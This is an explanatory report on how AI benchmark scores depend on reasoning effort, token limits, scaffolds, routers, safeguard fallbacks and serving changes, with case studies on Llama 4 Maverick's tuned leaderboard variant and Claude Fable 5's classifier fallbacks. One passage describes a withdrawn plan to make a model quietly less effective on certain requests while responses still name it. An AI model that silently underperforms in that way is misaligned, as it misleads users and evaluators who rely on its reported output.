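# Which AI system a test score describes when reasoning effort, product tiers and scaffolds vary

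## What a model name leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and people usually quote a result as a model's name and a number. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. The main difference between the two runs was the scaffold, meaning the software around the model. Both scores are correct, but either one quoted alone would give readers a very different idea of GPT-6 Astra than the other would.

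A test measures a configuration, meaning everything that determines how the tested system runs. This includes settings and software that the model's name does not mention, so much can vary under one name.

### From weights to an answer

A language model is a program built around a neural network, and training it produces a very large collection of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, which training repeatedly adjusts to improve performance. Training compute (often "training FLOP") is the number of arithmetic operations this training takes, and it stays the same however anyone runs the model afterwards.

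Running a trained model is called inference. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one pass of arithmetic, it uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the model produces a stop signal or reaches a limit. The pick usually involves chance, so the same weights can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

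A reasoning model works the same way but writes a good deal before it answers. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* defines it as a model that outputs an intermediate trace, working through the task step by step. Chat products often hide this trace. The model calculates each token from the text before it, including the trace, so a longer trace means more computation and more intermediate results to build on.

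Many developers let users adjust the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, such as low, high or max, without changing the model's weights. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the setting is a line in the instructions at the start of the prompt. The same line would have little effect on a model that hadn't been trained to respond to it. Raschka gives the example of Inkling, whose developers penalized each token more heavily during training when the prompt asked for low effort.

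A model by itself only produces text. To repair software or play a game, it needs a program called a scaffold, which many sources call a harness. The scaffold assembles the prompt, lists the available tools, detects a tool request in the model's output, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also lists retries, summaries of long histories and the stopping rule among the scaffold's functions. Designs differ widely. Among the coding scaffolds compared in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never trims the history, while Claude Code provides dedicated file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries.

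Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds of harness. The agent harness is what this report calls the scaffold, and the evaluation harness is the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records runs and grades them. A statement that every model ran "in the same harness" could refer to either.

Commercial products add further components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

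### What lies between a request and a score

In roughly the order in which a request meets them, these are the things that can change a result:

1. Product tier or router: the commercial label on the service (Pro, Fast, a restricted-access name), or software that chooses a model for each request.
2. Safeguards: checks that may block a request, or pass it to a different and usually weaker model (a safeguard fallback).
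3. Snapshot: one dated, fixed version of a model, which the provider's exact identifier names.
4. Reasoning effort: the setting that changes how much the model reasons before it answers.
5. Token limit: a hard ceiling on the text the model may read or write in a task, separate from the effort setting.
6. Scaffold and tools: the surrounding software and what it allows the model to do, such as run code or search the web.
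7. Number of attempts: how many times the system tries each task.
8. Selection rule: how several attempts become one result, for instance by majority vote or by counting any success.
9. Grader: the code, model or person that decides whether a result passes.
10. Benchmark version: the edition of the test, and which subset of its tasks the tester used.

The order is approximate because some parts act more than once. Anthropic says on a support page that its safeguards also check files and search results the model reads during a task, so a block can come partway through.

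The sampling budget consists of the number of attempts and the selection rule. A common way to report it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A score also depends on the grader and the benchmark version, which are part of the test rather than the tested system.

Several of these seemingly minor parts can change a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a generation limit can cut off a valid response before it reaches the answer, and how the extractor, the code that picks out the final answer, can change the score given to identical text. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models under varied settings and found that the scoring method changed results more than any other setting. The two methods were grading the answer a model writes and comparing the probabilities it assigns to ready-made answers.

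Tools can change what a test measures. When Liu and Han gave coding agents web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Those runs measured whether the agent could look up a fix, and Liu and Han discarded them.

The benchmark version matters because subsets differ in difficulty. ARC Prize has a public set of ARC-AGI-3 tasks and a semi-private set that it uses for official scores, and the public set is harder. Its testing policy counts a submission's scores on the two sets as in good agreement if they are within 15 percentage points of each other. An "ARC-AGI-3 score" that does not name the set could therefore differ by that much from the same submission's score on the other set, even when the two are considered to agree.

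Authors define "configuration" differently. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, defines it as a base model plus the parameters of the call, so each effort setting of one model counts as a separate configuration. Liu and Han also include the scaffold and the task set. This report includes the scaffold but not the test, since a tester may want to run one configuration on many tests.

### The score as a function

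With the terms in place, a score can take the form of a function:

S(weights, effort, limit, attempts, scaffold, safeguards; test)

The arguments before the semicolon describe the system. The scaffold includes the tools, and the selection rule is grouped with the attempts. The product tier and the snapshot are not separate arguments because they affect the score by determining the other arguments, mainly the weights and the safeguards. The grader and the benchmark version are part of the test. Zhang and colleagues write the score of model M under harness H as B(M, H), a shorter form that combines choices a tester makes separately.

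A model name specifies at most the weights, and often not even those. Raschka describes "GPT-5.6" as a family of three sizes with separate weights, each with five or six effort settings. That makes 15 to 18 combinations, before counting different scaffolds or token limits. Adding the size identifies the model within the family, and adding the snapshot identifies its version, but the effort setting, scaffold and token limit are still unspecified.

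Two model names can also refer to the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Readers can therefore infer something about the safeguards from the name, but not how often they were triggered during a particular test. If the safeguards passed some tasks to another model, the score combines results from two sets of weights under one name.

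Even a complete list of arguments does not determine the published score exactly, because every run involves chance. S is best understood as the average score over many runs, and a single run as one sample. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, differed by up to 6 points. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

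How much the other settings change a score depends heavily on the test, and the ARC-AGI-3 pair is an extreme case. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Reasoning effort can matter just as little. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored between 89.6% and 91.6% at every effort setting from low to xhigh, with the low setting run in a fast mode. An unreported setting is therefore not always a serious problem, but the settings are still not safe to omit, because readers can't tell from a model's name whether a test behaves like ARC-AGI-3 or like *cua-speedrun*.

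Academic papers usually omit the settings of the models they test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Of the 524 full texts that concerned models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on or off. They argue that a claim about a model's capabilities without its settings is really a claim about a testing configuration, and they propose a reporting checklist.

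### Three questions that a score may answer

The right configuration depends on whether someone wants to know what the weights can do at their best, what a customer receives, or how models compare under equal conditions.

Anyone worried about misuse needs to know what the weights can do at their best. A typical case is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a system could give substantial help with severe harm, for example in biology or cyberattack. The target is the highest value of S when the weights are fixed and everything else can vary. Testers cannot try every combination, so a measured score is only a lower bound on that value, apart from the noise of a single run. Elicitation is the work of raising the score through better settings, prompts and tools. It sometimes includes fine-tuning, a little further training that changes the weights themselves. Testers remove safeguards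 if possible, because safeguards hide an ability without removing it.

Leaving out the configuration is most misleading when the configuration is weak. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small older model, with no reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes in its abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. The failure may be real for that configuration, but it doesn't limit how well a stronger one would do, even with the same weights.

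A hospital or software firm choosing a product needs a test that uses the tier it will pay for, an effort setting it can afford and the scaffold its staff will work in. Safeguards should stay on, because refusals and fallback answers are part of what the customer gets. The sampling budget should also match the customer's use, since a customer often receives one answer and has nobody to pick the correct one out of ten. For products that have to work every time, Anthropic recommends pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A seller could truthfully report either pass^3 or pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts, pass^3 is about 42% and pass@3 is about 98%.

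Zhang and colleagues hold that a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent, meaning the model and scaffold together. That favours the customer's reading of the score, but only if the customer runs the same scaffold as the tester.

Comparing models means holding everything except the weights constant. ARC Prize's lower figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a scaffold designed for this, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. The higher figure comes from a scaffold that uses context-management features OpenAI designed for the model, which is closer to measuring what the weights can do.

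Equal test conditions are hard to arrange. Effort settings have no common unit. Inkling takes a number between 0 and 1, while OpenAI's models take words, and "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning from two developers. A shared scaffold may also suit one model better than another. In Liu and Han's runs, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. A ranking from one scaffold therefore may not hold in another. Zhang and colleagues accept such a ranking if the tester discloses the scaffold. Their alternative is to run every model in every scaffold, which is more informative but soon becomes expensive. Seven models in three scaffolds make 21 combinations before any reruns.

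## Establishing which model answered

Before using a score for any purpose, a tester needs to find out which model's weights produced the answers, and the name on the service isn't enough to establish this. A company may enter a specially tuned variant on a leaderboard, a router may choose a model for each question, a safeguard may pass some questions to a weaker model, and a provider may change how it runs a model without renaming it. In documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the effect on scores ranged from no measurable change to a drop of 38 points.

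### A tuned variant: Llama 4 Maverick

The software developer Willison (2025) describes LMArena as a public leaderboard where people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better response. LMArena uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often each side wins from the gap between their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons.

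In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In a launch post that Willison reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, praised the model's ratio of performance to cost and added that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then discovered that the arena version, which Meta had optimised for conversation, was not the model Meta had published.

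Meta's reply to the news site The Verge was somewhat evasive, in heise online's view. The company said it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was a chat-optimised variant, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Al-Dahle rejected a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks themselves.

LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had entered this one under an accurate name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But the leaderboard carried no warning that the result didn't apply to the model readers could download. In a statement on 8 April, which Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version to the arena so that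 it would get its own rating, and changed its leaderboard policies to prevent a repeat.

The 1417 was a real measurement, but of weights that nobody outside Meta could obtain. It is also weak evidence about the released model, because Meta had tuned the variant for the very thing LMArena measures, which is what people prefer to read. The word "experimental" was in the announcement all along, and it was easy to miss. (OpenAI's o3-preview and the o3 it later released are another such pair.)

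### Routers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users saw one name, but a router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Developers using OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs call a model, chose the model themselves.

Anyone who typed benchmark questions into ChatGPT therefore tested the router along with the models behind it. The mix of models could change with the questions or even their wording, since a hard problem phrased casually might go to the fast model. To test one set of weights, a tester should call that model through the API. Keeping the router makes sense when the aim is to measure what ChatGPT's users receive, but the tester should report that it was used.

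Scores under one model name can differ a good deal between an app and a developer tool. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, OpenAI's Astra passes 15.8% of tasks in the coding agent Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, according to the page for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Routing could explain the gap, but the two products also have different scaffolds and may run at different effort settings, and these two scores aren't enough to separate the causes.

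### Two products on one set of weights: Claude Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. Its announcement describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers over-cautious to release the model sooner. Most requests about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones, triggered them, and Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead. According to Anthropic's early data, more than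 95% of sessions involved no fallback to another model.

Testers saw different things depending on how they accessed the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Anthropic's own apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer, so an evaluator who saved only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

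Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal instead of an answer unless the tester had switched on a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page for developers, the refusal arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a script that checks for errors won't detect it. In a sample refusal from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the model field still names Claude Fable 5 and the content is empty. A grader marks this empty response wrong, and the tester may mistake a blocked question for one the model failed.

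Results from long tasks are harder to attribute to one model, because a classifier can intervene after Fable has done part of the work. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks, most refusals with the later Fable 5.1 came after the analysis had begun. In the median refusal of this kind, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the result reflects both models' work.

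### How evaluators scored the mixture

Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, tested Fable 5 before the launch. It enabled the fallback, counted every answer and included "Opus 4.8 as fallback model" in the label. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of tasks, most of them scientific questions, and the two models together ranked first with a score of 64.9. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is compatible with this, because it measures the share of sessions in ordinary use, where scientific questions are less common than in these benchmarks.

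On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the safeguards intervened in 9% of tasks and the blended score was 53%. Counting those tasks as failures would give a score between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 got right.

In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI also gives frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions as the reason for using the fallback. The refusal rate on such questions was close to 100%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counts every refusal as a failure.

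Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks led by the University of California, Berkeley. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, where the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic and could happen in the middle of a task. They separated the results, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those that its safeguards diverted. The gap is not a clean comparison of the two models, because the classifiers selected the diverted tasks by subject and those subjects may be harder.

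In the main results of Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, the combined figure of 22.0% stands beside the label "Claude Code (Fable 5)". GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 24.0%, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code 15.8%. On a public set of about 150 tasks, the two points between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 amount to three tasks. (The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, on which the best pass rate is 45.9%.)

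ARC Prize did not run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic requires users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to submit its private test questions under that policy, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing the questions over.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5 directly. A score without classifiers describes a version the public can't access, and Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score with them may go out of date. Both points are right, but a tester concerned with misuse wants the score without classifiers anyway, and a customer can use the score with them if it comes with a date.

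ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, is the extreme case, with a fallback rate of 100% according to a chart in the same article. With the fallback on, a "Fable 5" score on ProgramBench would be a score for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8.

### Why one score collapsed and another barely moved

Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards refused. That score ranked second. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The same change lowered the score on the Vals Index, a composite of economically useful tasks, only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

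Some algebra explains the difference. Let r be the share of questions that the safeguards refuse, a the share of the remaining questions that Fable 5 gets right, and q the share of refused questions that Opus 4.8 gets right. Then:

Score with fallback = (1 − r)a + rq

Score with refusals as failures = (1 − r)a

The two scores differ by rq, the share of all test questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal. The drop does not depend on Fable 5's own accuracy, a.

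On GPQA Diamond, rq is 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points. Opus 4.8 can't have correctly answered more questions than the safeguards blocked, so r is at least 37.62%. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly by itself, so r is at most 44.44%. The safeguards therefore blocked roughly two questions in five. Within those limits, Fable 5 was right on 89% to 100% of the questions it answered, and Opus 4.8 was right on 85% to 100% of the rest.

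So the 55.56% mainly reflects how much of GPQA Diamond is in subjects the classifiers block. The 93.18% is an average over two models, both near the top of the scale. thezvi notes that Anthropic considers the test saturated, at 94%. A tester can't detect a substitution from the score on a saturated test, because the substitute does about as well.

On the Vals Index, rq is only 0.22 points, probably because the safeguards refused few tasks, though it could also mean that they refused many and Opus 4.8 failed nearly all of them. Vals AI says the fallback mainly affected GPQA, Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU. The Index averages over many kinds of work, which dilutes the effect of refusals in two or three subjects. A reader who saw only the Index would think that refusals hardly matter, but a chemist who used the API without a fallback could find a large share of their questions unanswered.

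### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) calls them "two configurations" of one model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) names two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, so up to three sets of weights contributed to the scores. It also reports how many tasks involved a fallback, so readers can calculate a third score, the pass rate on tasks that Fable 5.1 finished alone. The last column below is derived from Vals AI's figures.

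| Test | Fallback results counted | Fallback results as failures | Tasks with no fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (23 of 267 tasks with fallback) | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% (211 of 244) |
| SRE Bench (195 of 262 tasks with fallback) | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

On SRE Bench, the three methods give Fable 5.1 scores of 10.69%, 22.90% and 41.8%. The highest comes closest to describing the model's weights, but it covers only the 67 tasks, about a quarter of the total, that the classifiers did not block. Comparing it with the result of a model that had fewer blocked tasks would require that model's score on the same 67.

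Fable 5.1's overall Vals Index score fell from 67.87% to 66.85% when fallback results counted as failures. These scores are not comparable with Fable 5's 75.14% in June. Vals AI now lists Fable 5 at 66.54% and Fable 5.1 at 63.29%, both lower than at their release, which suggests that the Index has changed.

Anthropic's own results for 5.1 show roughly how much its safeguards lowered one score. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reproduces the company's table for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks on which Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The cause of the gap is clear, since Anthropic's footnote attributes it to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened. The size of the gap is only approximate. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the runs were independent, the 5.1-point gap is a little under two standard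 errors of the difference.

The table also lists Fable 5 at 42.0%. The rise from there to 55.8% does not reliably measure the improvement in the weights, because the safeguards on the two versions may have intervened on different numbers of tasks. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would give a closer estimate. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave both Fable models a zero wherever the safeguards intervened, which is the stricter of Vals AI's two methods.

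Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.2 in November 2026. The problem is also no longer confined to Fable. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models with classifiers that can decline a request. Readers of a score for a recent Claude model, including one from a dangerous-capability evaluation, need to know which safeguards were on.

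### Changes in serving behind one name

A provider can change how it runs a model for users at any time, and some model names are designed to allow this. OpenAI's API offered an alias, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which always pointed to whichever model ChatGPT was using. In March 2025 OpenAI put a new version behind it and said that a dated model would follow in the coming weeks. Willison called the alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning. Two testers who used it a month apart could have recorded the same name for different weights.

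Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after its launch and brought it back in July 2026 with an additional cybersecurity classifier. The data company Mercor tested both versions on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the original a score of 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the re-released model scored 54.8%, about midway between the original and Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%.

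Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The scores fit this explanation. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software from its monitoring data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Tasks about connecting software systems lost only two points. On APEX-Agents, which covers work in law, banking and consulting, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3%, so a tester who checked the re-release only on office work would have missed the drop.

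Anthropic had also planned a change that testers could hardly have noticed. At launch, the system card described a further safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models. According to the passage thezvi quotes, the safeguard would be invisible to the user and would make Fable 5 less effective at this kind of work without switching to another model. It would do this through changes to the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the network's internal signals as it runs) or slight fine-tuning. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

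Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours. According to the change log in its revised system card, flagged requests of this kind now fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do. Still, the original plan showed that a provider can weaken a model for selected requests while every response carries the correct model name. Under that plan, Fable 5 could have scored low on a benchmark about training language models, with no refusal in the logs to explain the score.

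Sometimes only a default changes. Maier (2026) recounts in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that maintainers of Claude Code said the model would, from 9 February 2026, decide by default how long to think instead of following a budget set by the user. Maier complains more broadly that the seller controls how hard a hosted model works and customers cannot see the setting, so they could not tell if it were secretly lowered. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of doing this, and he presents no evidence that it did.

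The company that hosts an open-weight model is often not the one that trained it. Hosts can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually makes the model faster but introduces small errors into its calculations. Hosts may also format prompts differently or set different limits on answer length. Two hosts can therefore offer a model under the same name but return different answers.

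Closed models can also differ between hosts. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* documents this for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Inspect can retry a refused Claude request on another model, but only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, it ignores the retry setting and gives a warning. The same test script could therefore produce scores like Vals AI's 93.18% on one host and 55.56% on another, and a tester who missed the warning would not know why.

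### Checks a tester can run

A tester should request a dated snapshot where the provider offers one, and record the exact identifier, the host and the date of the run. This avoids an alias that moves to new weights, but the provider could still change classifiers, compression or default settings behind the same identifier. Some identifiers also have no date. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5, for example, gives developers only `claude-fable-5`.

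It helps to read the model field in every response, because it should show when a fallback model has answered. The stop reason is needed too, since a refusal with no fallback still carries the requested model's name. The sample code in Anthropic's *Fallback credit* prints both. The model field is only the provider's own statement, however. It would not have revealed the safeguard that Anthropic planned and withdrew, because the weakened model would still have been Fable 5. It also can't show that a host has compressed the weights.

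Saving full logs from the start is much easier than rerunning an expensive test. Inspect's logs record which model served each generation, and in Claude Code a separate log event is the only trace of a switch between models. With these logs, a tester can sort tasks into those that one model finished alone and those that two models shared. The logs don't show which model's contribution decided a shared task, and they omit any event that the provider or the scaffold doesn't record.

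Evaluators should count refusals and fallbacks separately for each test and subject, because an average can hide a test in which another model handled most of the tasks. Anthropic uses the same stop reason for a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself, but a category field distinguishes them. Publishing the number of affected tasks with the score under both scoring rules lets readers do the arithmetic above themselves. A refusal count can't show whether a model answers every question a little worse than it did before.

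**Repeating a fixed set of probe questions** before, during and after a test is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on what the provider reports. The questions should be private. Maier argues that public benchmarks can't reveal a change in the quality of service, because a provider could easily recognise their published questions and treat them differently from ordinary requests.

Probes need many questions to detect small changes. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right, and the tester wants a drop of five percentage points to equal two standard errors. With independent questions in each round, that takes about 800 questions per round. Using the same questions in both rounds reduces the number, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

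Probes also miss changes in subjects they don't cover, as Mercor's flat results on office work show. When a probe score falls, the tester learns that something has changed but not what. For a closed model, only the provider can say whether the cause was new weights, a new classifier or a new default. With open weights, a tester can download the published files, run them without compression and compare their answers with the host's answers to the same questions.

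## Setting reasoning effort and token limits

A tester who knows exactly which model is running still has to choose its reasoning effort. That choice can account for the entire score or make no difference. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave coding agents 20 feature requests for a web application, running each request three times at the default effort setting and three times at the highest. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in none of its 60 runs at the default setting and in 16 of 60 at the highest. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 19 runs at each setting, but its runs at the highest setting cost twice as much.

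### How a model learns to reason at several lengths

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives an unusually complete recipe for training a model to follow an effort setting. As in gpt-oss, the setting is a line at the start of the model's instructions. It contains an effort number from 1 to 100. The model learns what the number means through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and its weights shift towards whatever earned more reward. For each problem, the model writes several answers at each of several effort numbers. Every reasoning token reduces the reward, most heavily at low effort, as in Inkling's training. DeepSeek compares each answer only with others written at the same effort.

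For an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens at effort b, the deduction is:

deduction = min{C, k(b) × ℓ / L}, where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

L is a reference length and C is the largest deduction allowed. The penalty rate k(b) is k₀ at the lowest effort, b_min, and falls to about 37% of its value each time the effort number rises by τ.

The formula makes effort work roughly like a dial for length. Another token is worth writing only if it raises the chance of solving the problem by more than it costs, so the best place to stop is where the gain per token equals k(b)/L. DeepSeek assumes that this gain shrinks exponentially, as a × e^(−ℓ/s), where s is larger for problems on which extra reasoning stays useful for longer. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the preferred length:

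ℓ*(b) = constant + (s/τ) × (b − b_min)

Preferred length therefore rises linearly with the effort number, and more steeply on problems with a large s. This is DeepSeek's approximation, and real lengths can differ. The formula also describes length, not accuracy. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this kind of training guarantees that a higher setting will outperform a lower one on a given task.

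Raschka describes how other developers built similar controls. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of work, and then combined their behaviour in a single model. On simple checkable tasks, an answer that exceeded its token budget earned −1, less than the 0 for a wrong answer. NVIDIA added a medium-effort mode to Nemotron 3 Ultra by training it on another model's medium-effort answers. Qwen3 has a simpler on-off switch. To turn reasoning off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model goes straight to the answer.

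Users normally see none of this. They choose a named effort level from a menu or put it in a field of the API request. If a request to Claude omits the field, the model's default effort level applies, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### How a token limit differs

Effort affects how long a model tends to reason, while a token limit forces it to stop. The simplest limit is an output ceiling, where the software ends generation at a fixed token count, even in the middle of a sentence. A reasoning budget instead closes the reasoning block at the chosen count and lets the model answer from the reasoning it has done so far. Qwen3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra support such budgets, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron on randomly shortened reasoning to prepare it for them. DeepSeek's effort number sets no ceiling, so a low-effort run on a hard problem can still be long.

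Stating a token limit in the prompt doesn't enforce it either. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a stated token limit for questions from GPQA Diamond. When they raised the limit from 512 to 16,384, the median length of the model's reasoning went from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. At the lowest limit, only 1.9% of runs stayed within it.

Real token limits have a large effect on scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Carlon and colleagues stopped the same model at different points in its reasoning and recorded its leading answer each time. It answered 50.4% of questions correctly with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% when uninterrupted.

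A token limit can also make a model score lower at high effort than at low or medium effort. Carlon and colleagues let OpenAI's gpt-oss models finish at low or medium effort, then cut off high-effort runs at the same length. The finished runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. When runs were instead stopped at 512 tokens, most of the lower setting's advantage came from questions that it had finished and the higher setting had not. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to run to the end. A tester who raises the effort without raising the token limit may therefore record a lower score that has little to do with the model's ability.

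### When the limit leaves no answer

On many services, the output token limit covers the reasoning as well as the visible answer. A model can therefore reach the limit before it starts to answer. The tester then receives an empty reply, which a grader marks wrong, as it would an empty refusal.

In *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B returned 42 empty replies out of 234 because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens. O'Hare reran the affected questions, in both arms of the comparison, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and only three replies were still empty. A related experiment kept the 1,536-token limit and lost 36% to 50% of replies this way. A later version allowed 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, and lost 1.8% to 5.4%.

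If a grader had marked the empty replies wrong, a model with 42 empty replies out of 234 could have scored at most 82%, even if all its other answers were correct. With half of the replies empty, the maximum would have been 50%.

Testers can easily fix this by counting empty and cut-off replies (the stop reason in the API response normally identifies them), raising the token limit until they are rare, and publishing how many remain. Rerunning only the failures at a higher limit, as O'Hare did, saves money, but the average then combines results from two token limits. O'Hare reports running 25 question pairs at 4,096 tokens and 89 at 1,536.

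Limits on time and money work the same way. In the Rails tests, two of Fable 5.1's runs at maximum effort reached the 90-minute limit, and three of Muse Spark 1.3's reached a $60 limit. Sun and colleagues counted a run on one benchmark as a failure if it cost more than $5, even when its solution was correct. On another benchmark, they multiplied the time limits by three to nine for four models accessed through a different host, because a slow server, as well as a slow model, can cause a run to reach a fixed time limit.

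### The same word at different companies

The settings in the Rails tests show how little the labels have in common. Each percentage in this table comes from 60 runs.

| Model | Default → top setting | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 |
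| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
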